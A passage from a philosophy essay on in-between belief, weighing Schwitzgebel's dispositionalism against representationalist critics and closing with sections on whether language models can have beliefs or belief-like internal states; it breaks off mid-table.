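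Rowbottom replies that the ability to recall something may vanish in a moment, and that Schwitzgebel could not have recalled the surname when blind drunk, even while he lived across the hall. If failing in some contexts were enough to put someone in between believing and not believing, there would be no full beliefs. But Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper suggests an answer, because it treats a general shutdown of the mind as an excuse for such failures. Extreme drunkenness interferes with recall of nearly everything, whereas someone who is sober, attentive and trying to remember has no such excuse.

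Forgetting also has more stages than Rowbottom's reply suggests. Schwitzgebel describes forgetting the phone number of his last apartment in Berkeley. At first he could recall it easily, but later it took effort and he sometimes failed. By the time of writing he needed a prompt, and he expected that eventually he would only be able to pick the number out of a list. With a good prompt he might be completely confident of the number, and without one he might have no idea. Lucille, who recognises Gretl's name but can't produce it, is partway through the same process. Schwitzgebel thinks this way of failing to match a profile is so familiar that it doesn't strike us as irrational.

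The second case is Roshini, who teaches fourth grade. When she lists the low prime numbers for her class, she always correctly leaves out 1. But she sometimes gives a definition of primes that includes 1, and most of the time she would agree with it. If someone pressed her, she would correct the definition.

In the third case, Antonio feels sure during a church service that a divine force guides the world, and when a child is born or a friend dies, he feels certain that God is involved. At other times, he feels just as strongly that there is no God. Rowbottom objects that strong feelings are a poor guide to belief, and cites Ramsey's remark that no one feels strongly about things they take for granted. Schwitzgebel can agree that feelings are not enough, because they are only one part of the profile. But the example then needs more detail, because Antonio is more clearly in between if what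 he infers and what he is willing to do also change from one situation to the other.

### A professor who avows racial equality

Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) gives such detail about a white American philosophy professor. (He calls her Juliet, but she has no connection with the Juliet who forgets Romeo's phone number.) She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling and defends it with complete sincerity. Yet most of her spontaneous reactions go the other way. We can compare her with the profile for believing that all races are equally intelligent:

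| Disposition | Kind | Does she have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Says sincerely that all races are equally intelligent | Behavioural | Yes |
| Argues for this when someone disputes it | Behavioural | Yes |
| Affirms it silently when she thinks about the matter | Phenomenal | Yes |
| Feels shocked by openly racist opinions | Phenomenal | Yes |
| On the first day of term, finds that black students look as bright as the others | Phenomenal | No |
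| Feels no extra surprise when a black student makes an insightful comment | Phenomenal | No |
| Gives equally good essays the same grade, whatever the student's race | Behavioural | No |
| Needs no more evidence to conclude that a black job applicant is intelligent than that a white one is | Cognitive | No |

If we say that she believes in racial equality, people will wrongly expect her to have the last four of the eight dispositions, and if we say that she doesn't, they will wrongly expect her to lack the first four. Either answer can still be good enough for a limited purpose. "Yes" will do if we only want to know which side she would take in a debate, and "no" is a fair warning from one black student to another who is thinking of taking her class. But anyone who wants to know what to expect of her in general needs to know which of the dispositions she has and which she lacks.

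The four yeses out of eight don't mean that she half-believes it, because we could divide her skill in argument into ten separate dispositions and get a different fraction. Rowbottom raises this problem for Schwitzgebel's talk of the "proportion" of dispositions a person has, since a proportion seems to require a definite total. The total is arbitrary, but the table still shows which dispositions she has and which she lacks. It also shows that the division isn't simply between her words and her feelings, because she feels both shock at racist opinions and surprise at clever black students.

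The professor's reactions are harder to excuse as mere habit than those of a man who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground. Schwitzgebel agrees that such a man may still believe the floor will support him. The man's failure to match the profile is narrow, since his fear has little effect on the conclusions he draws. The professor fails to match it in the classroom, on hiring committees and in conversation with cashiers, and her failures include considered judgments about how good an essay or an applicant is. She may know this and try to correct it. Sometimes she makes a point of interpreting black students' comments generously, but she can't always be vigilant, and her generosity sometimes turns into condescension.

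Schwitzgebel argues that in-between cases must exist because excuses must have limits. If we could excuse every failure, we could defend any claim about anyone's dispositions. So some failures must count against such claims, and some people will have only part of a profile. Since no sharp line separates having enough of it from having too little, "believes" is a vague word like "tall". There may be no good yes-or-no answer to whether a man of five foot eleven is tall, but we can always give his height.

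Tumulty adds that "in-between belief" doesn't name a further state of mind alongside believing and imagining, just as someone who sings "Tea for Two" badly need not be singing some other song well.

### Uncertainty, changes of mind, ignorance and insincerity

In-between believing differs from being unsure, though the two are easy to confuse. Ellen, an example in Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper, studied Spanish for four years at school and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly uses words such as "anarquista" as masculine when they refer to a man. She would reject the rule if one of these words came to mind, but usually none does. Schwitzgebel denies that we can describe her as having some intermediate level of confidence, such as 60%. Someone with 60% confidence would tend to hedge whenever the subject came up, while Ellen is confident of the rule in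 some situations and confident that it is false in others.

Low confidence can put someone in between believing and not believing. As people become less sure, they hesitate more and feel less surprise at being wrong, so they match the profile of a believer less well. Schwitzgebel claims that this is only one way of partly matching the profile. Rowbottom thinks that degrees of belief could account for the other ways too, if those degrees change with context.

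On that view, Ellen's state looks more like a series of changes of mind. Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Geraldine, has a teenage son, Adam, who smokes marijuana. Over lunch she criticizes the parenting of a friend whose daughter uses drugs, and she sincerely denies that Adam has a similar problem. When he comes home at 2 a.m. with bloodshot eyes, she is frightened and sees through his denials. We could say that she changes her mind between lunch and 2 a.m., but that doesn't tell us what she believes while she is working on a client's account and not thinking about Adam. There should be an answer, because beliefs don't lapse when people fall asleep or turn to something else. Schwitzgebel's answer is that she has all of these dispositions throughout.

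The professor's case is another problem for the idea that people like her keep changing their minds. When grading a black student's essay on racial equality, she might underrate it while agreeing with its conclusion. Her two tendencies would then operate at the same moment, so they can't belong to beliefs she holds at different times.

Schwitzgebel stipulates all the relevant facts in these examples, and there is still no good yes-or-no answer, so our ignorance of what other people think can't explain them. Nor can the believer's ignorance of the fact in question, because someone who has never heard of a fact has hardly any of the dispositions in its profile and so lacks the belief. Ignorance puts people in between only when it concerns something related, as with the child who is confused about who the Pilgrims were.

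Unlike the professor, a landlord who professes racial equality only to avoid a lawsuit would not silently affirm it. The professor means what she says. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely assert something without believing it, which would make her case impossible. Schwitzgebel rejects that view and suggests that sincerity may require only a judgment, or fewer dispositions than full belief does.

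### Judgment and belief

A judgment, in this sense, is an event in which someone considers a matter and comes to a conclusion. A belief is a standing condition, and a sincere judgment doesn't always produce one. In an example from the 2010 paper, Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and he realises at once that he must take another route. He still drives towards the bridge on each of the next two mornings. He also forgets to allow extra time, and he asks his spouse to collect the dry cleaning although his new route goes right past the shop.

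Schwitzgebel suggests that Ben may fully believe the bridge is closed while he reads the email, and then go back to being in between. He also thinks that Ben *knows* all along that the bridge is closed. Most theorists of knowledge would reject this combination, because they hold that knowing something requires believing it. In Schwitzgebel's view, knowledge is a capacity and belief is a tendency. Ben can use the information about the bridge, but he tends not to.

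Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman count the judgment as the belief in such cases. They reserve the word "belief" for the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument, and Gendler introduces the term *alief* for habitual and automatic responses. On this view, the professor believes in racial equality and has racist aliefs. Schwitzgebel replies that judgment and habit can't be separated so neatly. Habits also respond to evidence, since someone who starts parking in a new lot soon walks towards it automatically. Judgments can also resist evidence. He suspects that the professor's opinion on race is tied to her liberal politics, and that she would be very slow to give it up if good evidence against it appeared.

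David Hunter, by contrast, holds that people can have beliefs they judge to be false. If Schwitzgebel had to choose, he would lean towards Hunter's view in the professor's case, because her everyday behaviour affects her students and colleagues more than her rare moments of reflection do. But he thinks Hunter leaves out what she endorses when she considers the evidence, which we also want to know about a believer.

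A third option, which Brie Gertler seems to take, is to say that the professor has both beliefs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say something similar about people who defend a view they rejected a moment earlier. Schwitzgebel thinks such descriptions are confusing until someone specifies in which respects she acts on each belief, and that "she believes both" then adds nothing. On his account, nobody can fully believe both a proposition and its opposite, because nobody could match both profiles well. If we say instead that one part of her believes in equality and another doesn't, he asks how the parts communicate and how much they duplicate each other. Those questions are hard for anyone who defends the storage claim, but they don't arise for an access table, which could have one row for her arguments and another for her grading without dividing her mind into parts.

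Schwitzgebel's remaining, practical argument is that if sincere judgment were enough for belief, people could assure themselves that they had no racist or sexist beliefs just by checking what they would say. He applies this to himself. He judges that his family matters more than his work, but he leaves early, comes home late and thinks about philosophy on holiday. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2017) makes the same point about people who endorse the statement that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid. They fully believe it only if they also live accordingly.

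This is a good reason to have a word for the whole pattern of someone's dispositions, but a weaker reason to think the word must be "belief", since Gendler could reply that "alief" also draws attention to people's habits. Schwitzgebel accepts that the dispute is partly about terminology. He thinks there are only more and less useful ways to classify minds, and that a term as central to philosophy as "belief" should cover what matters most.

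### Superficialism

*Superficialism About Belief* places Schwitzgebel's account within a more general thesis. *Superficialism* about a property is the view that only superficial facts, not deep ones, determine whether something has it. For belief, the superficial facts concern a person's actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience. They also include cognitive transitions, such as drawing a conclusion, but Schwitzgebel ultimately understands these in terms of behaviour and experience. Joe's surprise therefore counts as superficial, even though nobody else can observe it directly.

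The deep facts concern how the mind works inside. If neuroscientists found a sentence stored in the professor's brain stating that all races are equally intelligent, a superficialist would say that this might help explain why she argues as she does, but wouldn't show that she really believes it. Schwitzgebel wrote in 2002 that once we know all of someone's dispositions, no further question remains about what they believe. Likewise, if neuroscientists found two separate stores, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum might expect, the stores could explain her pattern of dispositions without settling what she believes.

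Superficialists can still accept that beliefs cause behaviour. Something in Joe's brain presumably makes him go to the fridge. Schwitzgebel is willing to identify the belief with that underlying state, provided that the laws of nature ensure it always occurs with the right dispositions. But the dispositions determine which state counts as the belief.

People can accept in-between cases without being superficialists. *Representationalism* is the view that to believe something is to have a representation of it stored or used in the right way. Schwitzgebel presented his account in 2002 as a supplement to representationalism, and in 2010 he argued that representationalists should allow for in-between believing too, because a representation may play only part of the role required for belief. He has since become more critical of representationalism, arguing in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism,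 Boo!* that its supporters assume too much about how the mind is built. Others defend the opposite view, including Moore and Botterill (2023) in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*.

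## Do in-between cases show that belief is not a stored representation?

Schwitzgebel uses in-between cases to argue against representationalism, which he calls probably the dominant model of belief in recent academic philosophy in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022). His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If believing something consists in having a representation of it, there is almost always a yes-or-no answer to whether someone believes it.
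2. In many ordinary cases, there is no yes-or-no answer.
3. So believing something doesn't consist in having a representation of it.

The first premise includes "almost always" because few boundaries in nature are perfectly sharp. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), a blog post taken from his 2026 chapter, Schwitzgebel allows representationalists some borderline cases, but only brief or rare ones. The case of Konstantin's surname, which takes decades to forget, is neither brief nor rare. In *Gradual Belief Change in Children* (1999), he also argues that major steps in children's thinking are unlikely to happen instantly, so children must often spend time between understanding something and not understanding it.

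Representationalists have encouraged the first premise by speaking of a "belief box". In this picture, Joe believes that there is beer in the fridge if a sentence with that meaning is in his box, and a sentence is either in the box or not. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, reply that the picture was meant to explain how different attitudes can share a content, not to describe storage. Someone can believe that it will rain, hope that it will or doubt it, and in each case the mind uses the same representation in a different way. The picture leaves open how many stores of beliefs a person has and how the person retrieves beliefs from them.

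### Conflicting and hard-to-reach representations

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think beliefs are stored in fragments, which may contradict each other. Geraldine denies at lunch that her son smokes marijuana but suspects at 2 a.m. that he does. Schwitzgebel asked what she believes while she is busy with a client's account. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that she has stored both beliefs, and so believes both that he smokes it and that he doesn't. On this view, the fading surname is a problem of access. A stored name can vary in how many mental systems can use it, how easily, and under how many conditions. Tests of recall and recognition could tell these problems apart, but Schwitzgebel's description of the case doesn't include results from such tests.

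This reply challenges the second premise. Schwitzgebel says he stipulates all the relevant facts in his examples, and he does stipulate the person's dispositions. But if belief depends on what someone has stored, he leaves out the fact that matters, so the lack of an obvious answer doesn't show that there isn't one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that, on that view, ordinary judgments about who believes what will often fail, and they prefer to rely on psychology.

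Moore and Botterill sort the cases into two or possibly three kinds. They agree that the surname is a problem of access. Antonio, who is sure of God in church but argues otherwise in debates, has two conflicting beliefs. In the remaining cases, a conscious belief competes with a state that operates below consciousness. For example, Ben may drive towards the closed bridge out of habit because he is too groggy in the early morning to access what he read in the email. They compare this with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex steer around objects they say they can't see.

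Moore and Botterill extend this explanation to the white professor, but they use a version in which she professes that all races are equally beautiful and responds more favourably to pictures of white people. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum similarly suppose that an egalitarian fragment guides conscious planning and speech, while a racist one guides "low-level" behaviour such as crossing the street to avoid someone. Neither description fits the professor who underrates black students' essays and black job applicants, because her assessments of them are considered judgments. She might still have two fragments, but we would have to work out from her behaviour when each one guides her. An access table can record the same pattern of behaviour without assuming any stores.

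The two pairs of critics also disagree about the first premise. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum grant, for the sake of argument, that there is always a fact about whether someone has a given belief. Moore and Botterill deny that having a representation settles what a person believes, because they think the representation must also have the right sort of influence on behaviour, thought and feeling. They see no need for a general rule about how much influence is enough. Their view defeats the premise, but it also means that whether the professor believes in equality depends partly on how widely her egalitarian representation affects her life. Schwitzgebel would ask a very similar question about her dispositions.

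### Can degrees of belief cover the cases?

Rowbottom has no fundamental objection to in-between states, but thinks degrees of belief could describe them. Schwitzgebel had argued that Roshini's and Antonio's confidence doesn't simply rise and fall over time, because at a single time each is disposed to assert one thing in one situation and its opposite in another. Rowbottom replies that degrees of belief depend on background information. Someone can be confident that a picnic will go ahead if the forecast is dry and, at the same time, equally confident that it won't if the forecast is wet.

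This works only when the situations provide different information, and Ben has learned nothing new about the bridge when he drives towards it. Rowbottom also considers a version of Antonio whose bets on God's existence change with his mood alone. He suggests that in-between believing may just be having a degree of belief that is highly sensitive to context. But this describes how the person would respond in various contexts, and so describes their dispositions. The description is more precise than Schwitzgebel's, but it doesn't supply the missing yes-or-no answer. The account also gives the professor only one degree of belief at a time, although she may underrate an essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

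Degrees of belief can still weaken the first premise. *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?* (Rowbottom 2021) argues that even a representationalist in Fodor's tradition can accept that beliefs come in degrees. Rowbottom calls his theory *dispositional representationalism* because it appeals directly to dispositions. If it succeeds, a person can definitely have a representation without definitely having a full belief. The theory helps most with people who are unsure, and less with Ellen, whose confidence in a rule of Spanish grammar depends on the situation.

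### A billion beliefs about beer

In his 2026 chapter, Schwitzgebel raises the in-between cases again as one of three problems for representationalists. His target is now an "industrial-strength" representationalism, in the spirit of Jerry Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum, which combines four theses:

- Presence: in standard cases, someone who believes something has a representation with that content.
- Discreteness: in standard cases, a representation is either present in a mental system or absent from it.
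- Kinematics: rational actions and inferences result from beliefs and desires acting on one another because of their specific contents, or because of structural features that go with those contents.
- Specificity: each rational action or inference comes from activating a particular set of representations, as opposed to other, closely related ones.

*Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* tests Presence with the example of Cynthia, who has a few beers in her fridge. She presumably believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles, fewer than 101, and so on without end. Even setting aside the large numbers, she could describe the beer by its location, price, brand and other features. Nine features with ten possible values each give a billion combinations. If she stored just 1% of the corresponding beliefs, she would have ten million representations about the beer.

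Representationalists therefore distinguish *core* beliefs, which a person has stored, from *tacit* beliefs, which the person can quickly derive from them. Cynthia might store only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. But then nearly all her beliefs about the beer are tacit, and stored belief, supposedly the standard case, is rare. This definition of tacit belief also counts too many things as beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, so anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 isn't divisible by 3. It seems wrong to say that they believed it before doing the sum. And if someone's stored beliefs contradict each other, every claim follows from them, so the person would tacitly believe the many claims they could derive quickly.

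Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already proposed a test for what someone has stored. In an earlier paper, Schwitzgebel asked whether a person who believes there are eight planets also believes there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat this as an empirical question. If the person has stored only the first belief, they should take longer to judge the second, because they have to infer it. Schwitzgebel doubts that experimenters could separate the time an inference takes from the time it takes to understand the sentence. An experimenter could reduce this problem by teaching some people that there is beer in a fridge and others that there is Lucky Lager in it, then timing how long both groups take to judge each sentence. But if each group were faster on its own sentence, this might show only that people remember the wording they were taught.

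The other new problem is that Specificity requires a fact about whether Cynthia gets up for a beer because she represents that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the door, or some combination of the two. Schwitzgebel thinks we have no reason to expect such precision.

These objections have less force against Moore and Botterill, who hold that some beliefs are stored as maps or images. A single mental picture of the fridge could show where the bottles are and how many there are without a separate sentence for each fact. They would still need to distinguish what Cynthia already believes from what she could work out from the picture. Schwitzgebel would need to draw the same distinction, since someone who can quickly tell that 112 isn't divisible by 3 has some of the dispositions that go with believing it. Unlike someone who accepts Discreteness, though, he can leave the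 boundary vague.

### Do beliefs have typical dispositions?

Moore and Botterill think Schwitzgebel's own account fails because most beliefs have no dispositional profile. What people do depends on how a belief combines with everything else in their minds. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock wouldn't drink from it, but Socrates did. Someone who learns that there is beer in the fridge might throw it out, or leave the house because they regard it as contaminated by alcohol.

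They divide the connections between beliefs and desires into three classes. Some are customary. People who believe it is raining usually want to stay dry, so they take an umbrella. Others are active but variable. When they come to believe it is 6:30 a.m., one person goes back to sleep and another jumps out of bed to catch a train. In the third class, beliefs such as that Napoleon died on St Helena have hardly any regular connection with everyday desires. In their view, Schwitzgebel's examples come from the first class, where shared customs and preferences make a belief seem to have typical effects of its own. Defining beliefs by those effects is like defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on various kinds of transport.

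Schwitzgebel can reply to this objection, as to Chisholm's similar one, by including desires in the description of a disposition. In his example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous normally refuses to wear them but might put them on to repel an unwanted suitor. Schwitzgebel counts the tendency to wear them for that purpose as part of the belief. Moore and Botterill object that the list of such conditional dispositions would be endless. Schwitzgebel agrees that nobody could complete it, but says that ordinary people can recognise new items as they come up.

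The belief about Napoleon also involves more dispositions than Moore and Botterill allow. They consider mainly the disposition to say that he died on St Helena, which requires a wish to be informative. But someone who believes it would also be surprised to read that he died in Paris, and would conclude that he died on an island. These dispositions are alike in that each makes sense if Napoleon did die on St Helena. So Moore and Botterill are right that we need the content of a belief to see why its dispositions belong together. But that doesn't require a separate stored representation for each belief, because a map can also have content.

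Schwitzgebel also calls a dispositional profile a stereotype, a word Hilary Putnam had used for the typical observable features of natural kinds such as tigers. Moore and Botterill point out that an albino tiger lacks one of these features but is still a tiger because of its underlying nature. If beliefs were like tigers, their typical dispositions would help us recognise them, but something underneath would make them what they are. They infer that Schwitzgebel, who compares beliefs with personality traits, must mean something else by the word. But they think the comparison with traits also fails, because a short temper shows itself in definite ways and most beliefs don't.

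### What the experiments explain

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that psychologists have found regularities in belief that only representations explain. In an experiment by Bruner and colleagues, people asked to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than those asked for a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. In a standard deck, both instructions pick out the same cards, but the second contains two negations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that people given the second instruction first recognise a card as a spade and then have to work out that it is neither a diamond nor a heart. Because the two instructions are equivalent, Yalcin's and Hoek's questions cannot explain the difference either.

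A second experiment, by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, concerned a change of belief. Participants did a tedious task, turning knobs until they were back where they started. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the people waiting that it had been fun. Afterwards, those who had received $1 reported liking the task more than those who had received $20. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when something conflicts with what they believe. On their account, $20 gave participants a good reason to lie, but those who received $1 had lied for almost nothing. This conflicted with their belief that they were good people, and they removed the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

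This result counts against reinforcement theory, which predicted that people would like the task more if they received a larger reward. Schwitzgebel isn't committed to that prediction. He can also state the finding in his own terms, because the tendency to feel uncomfortable at contrary evidence is a phenomenal disposition. But his account doesn't explain why people reduce the discomfort in this way.

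Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite a study in which people read sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". A 3 shown too briefly to notice then made them respond more readily to an 8, but an 8 had no such effect on their response to a 3. This suggests that the mind applies a rule of inference to the structure of what it represents. The study may not be about belief, however, since people had no reason to believe an arbitrary sentence about numbers.

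### Describing the pattern and explaining it

A dispositionalist could say of the card experiment that believing one's task is to sort spades and clubs includes a disposition to sort quickly, while believing it is to sort cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts includes a disposition to sort slowly. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask where these dispositions come from. They think the dispositionalist's answer only redescribes the behaviour it should explain, and they make the same complaint about Elga and Rayo's version of fragmentation.

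The charge is too strong if it means that a dispositional account gives us no information. If we see Joe offer a guest a beer from the fridge and conclude that he believes there is some there, we can predict that he will be surprised to find the fridge empty, and that prediction could be wrong. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept a similar point about character, that knowing someone is conscientious helps us predict that they won't leave dirty dishes in the sink. But they object that neither kind of description gives a mechanism.

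They add a dilemma about whether beliefs cause anything. If a belief causes behaviour through some underlying state, that state must be either neural or psychological. They see no prospect of matching each belief with a kind of brain state. The natural candidates for a psychological state are representations, and on that option the dispute begins to look like one about words. If beliefs cause nothing, they can't serve as premises in inferences, because believing the premises is supposed to cause someone to believe the conclusion.

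Schwitzgebel replies that people can act because of what they believe without the belief being a separate inner cause, just as a glass can break because it is fragile. He compares belief with extraversion. An extravert's brain produces their tendency to be outgoing, but the tendency is what makes them an extravert. Stored representations could likewise produce Joe's dispositions without being his belief. This leaves the mechanism to psychology, so it doesn't answer the question about the cards, but Schwitzgebel never meant his account to do that.

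Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject this division of labour. They hold that if representations best explain the regularities in belief, then beliefs are relations to representations. That follows if "belief" names an underlying kind, as "tiger" does, but not if it works like "extravert", since finding the mechanism of human extraversion wouldn't rule out extraverts that are built differently.

To support the comparison with extraversion, Schwitzgebel imagines an alien whose mind is built as differently from ours as possible. It recoils at an advertisement for plaid dungarees, thinks less of anyone who wears them and would buy a pair only as a joke. He thinks most people would say the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. If we reserved "belief" for creatures with our architecture, we would soon want another word for what the alien and a human who dislikes the dungarees have in common,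 and that word would be more useful in everyday life. This is a good reason to have a word for the pattern, but psychologists who study how people revise beliefs may have equally good reasons to want one for the stored states.

The two sides therefore disagree much more about what makes someone a believer than about what causes their behaviour. They would disagree about the alien if it had no representations like ours, and about someone who had a sentence stored in memory but none of the associated dispositions. They needn't disagree about why the professor behaves as she does. An egalitarian fragment and a racist one may together cause her mixed pattern of speech, judgment and feeling, and that pattern may be what makes her in between believing and not believing that all races are equally intelligent.

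## In what sense can a language model believe something?

Schwitzgebel imagines an alien that acts, thinks and feels as if plaid dungarees were hideous. On his account, the alien believes that they are hideous, however its mind is built. Language models are also built very differently from us, but most scientists doubt that they feel anything. Schwitzgebel's account implies that a system without conscious experience lacks part of the dispositional profile for every belief, so it can at best be in between believing and not believing.

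### Belief without experience

People will still want to say what a model "thinks" or "knows", if only to predict what it will write. For this purpose Schwitzgebel introduces belief*, which is belief without any commitment to conscious experience. On his rough criterion, a model believes* P if:

- it consistently produces text that agrees with P when someone asks about P directly;
- it often produces such text when P is relevant to something else, for example when P supports an answer to another question;
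- it rarely denies P, claims not to know it, or denies something that plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*;
- when P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it usually produces Q or enters a state that makes Q easier to produce later;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

A model that always named Paris as the capital of France, but planned a tour of "the French capital" around Lyon, would pass the first test and fail the second.

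Schwitzgebel thought the models of early 2025 generally weren't stable enough to meet these conditions. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, giving it cobalt's atomic number, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in the right order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5's answers sometimes favored waffles over eggs, sometimes eggs over waffles, and sometimes neither. But he accepts that models are very stable about widely known facts such as the capital of France.

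Newer models may well get the manganese question right every time. They would then believe* one more thing, because the criterion applies to one proposition at a time. It is harder to classify the facts that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored but couldn't recall without intermediate reasoning, since the models met only some of the conditions. Schwitzgebel doesn't draw a sharp line around belief*, just as he doesn't around belief, so there can be in-between cases of belief* too.

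A model can therefore fall short of belief in two ways. It may lack conscious experience, which would affect all its possible beliefs equally. It may also give inconsistent answers about some propositions but not others, and only this second shortcoming is related to framing.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call an account of belief *wide dispositionalism* if it includes dispositions to have experiences, as Schwitzgebel's does, and *narrow dispositionalism* if it leaves them out. On Robert Stalnaker's narrow version, someone believes P if they are inclined to do what would serve their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini favour narrow accounts, arguing that if an advanced alien species made contact, we could know that its members had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel replies that we also ascribe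 beliefs to keep track of what someone silently thinks and feels, although he has no strong objection to a purely behavioural account. On a narrow account, belief* is very close to belief.

Stalnaker's definition mentions desires, and it isn't obvious what a language model desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore concentrate on *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with written records of observations, goals and plans. In one experiment, an agent in a simulated town had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party written into its description, and it invited residents and asked what activities they would like.

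Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for such an agent's belief that P is a sentence in its memory file stating that P. The sentence qualifies because of how the program uses it to guide what the agent does.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says a system has a *quasi-belief* that P if we can appropriately interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes P. This term sets aside even more than belief* does. Some philosophers think this is all there is to belief, but Chalmers leaves open whether models also have genuine beliefs. He accepts that models' answers are inconsistent in some areas, but thinks they are consistent enough elsewhere for the models to have many quasi-beliefs.

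Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that quasi-states are too easy to have, since even ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, might have them. Schwitzgebel's conditions are harder to meet in this respect, because they require a system to use P to work out other things, which ELIZA didn't do.

### A belief-like state inside the model

Representationalists need to find something inside the model that plays the role of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think the model's internals are also the most practical place to look. Researchers can test people's beliefs by offering them bets, but a model can't be paid. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number in the model's internal activations. They often use a *probe*, a separate program that learns to predict from these activations whether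 a sentence is true, without seeing the sentence.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a belief-like state:

- Accuracy: what researchers read from the state is mostly true on topics where they expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the readings are roughly consistent, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and don't change when a rewording preserves the meaning.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
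- Use: the model uses the state as a belief in determining what to write.

Schwitzgebel argues that representations are either present or absent, while beliefs are often in between. His argument doesn't apply to this kind of representationalism, because a state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy isn't enough, because other properties coincide with truth in a test of well-established facts. A probe might detect whether a claim is easy to verify online, or whether most Westerners believe it. Coherence isn't enough either, since the claims that most Westerners believe could also be consistent. To test for use, researchers can alter the state and check whether the model's output changes. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. If it recommends the newspaper after researchers push its state for "umbrellas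 help keep people dry" towards falsehood, this is evidence that it was using that state.

Herrmann and Levinstein want coherence partly so that we can understand a model as having roughly one view of the world. Bendaña and Mandelbaum would allow a believer to have several views, held in separate stores. A model with such stores might do badly on coherence and uniformity but still have beliefs in Bendaña and Mandelbaum's sense. Herrmann and Levinstein leave some room for this, saying that a model which tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

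In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein find better evidence for internal representations than for stable dispositions to act. One of their examples is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

The evidence about action is mixed. Coding agents now divide a goal into steps, write and test programs, and revise their plans when something fails. But users set their goals, sessions often start without any memory of earlier ones, and training may produce a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. It is also a problem for representationalists, because a state that guides answers under some prompts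 and not others may not play the role of a belief. An access table could still record the prompts under which the state guides answers.

### Reasons to deny that models believe anything

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, accepts that it is natural to say things like "my phone thinks we're in the car park". He urges more caution with language models, because their human-like conversation makes it easy to forget that a bare model only predicts what comes next in a sequence. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that prediction is what training rewards, and that tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text. Similarly, evolution rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, yet we form true beliefs.

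Shanahan's other reason is harder to answer. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) explains that if we ask a simple chatbot whether a pot is full of water, it can't look into the pot and report back. It therefore can't fully take part in the human practice of finding out what is true and telling others. This objection is strongest for facts about the model's surroundings. Most people who know that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk also know it only from others, although they can check many other things for themselves. Shanahan doesn't claim that no system based on a language model could have beliefs, and he thinks less caution is needed as systems gain cameras, robotic bodies and other ways to check facts about the world.

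Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that produces "Paris is the capital of France" hasn't asserted anything. It could still have a belief*, because Schwitzgebel's criterion depends on how we would interpret the text if a person had written it. But the argument would undermine treating a model's answers as sincere testimony about its beliefs.

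Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use similar considerations to support the opposite conclusion. Models can invent a name for something and then use it consistently. If having beliefs and intentions means that attributing them best explains one's behaviour, this is evidence that models have them. Someone who rejects that view of the mind has no reason to accept the conclusion.

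### Prompt, question and task

To apply Yalcin's or Hoek's account to a language model, we need to know which question the model faces. The prompt itself is only a string of text, whereas a question in their sense is a partition of the possible worlds. The prompt also sets a task, which determines what would count as a good response. The same question can appear in many prompts, and prompts that share most of their words can set different tasks:

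| Prompt | Question it raises | Task |
|---|---|---|
| At which club did Oasis play its first gig? | Which club it was | Name the club |
| Name the club where Oasis played its first gig. | Which club it was | Name the club |
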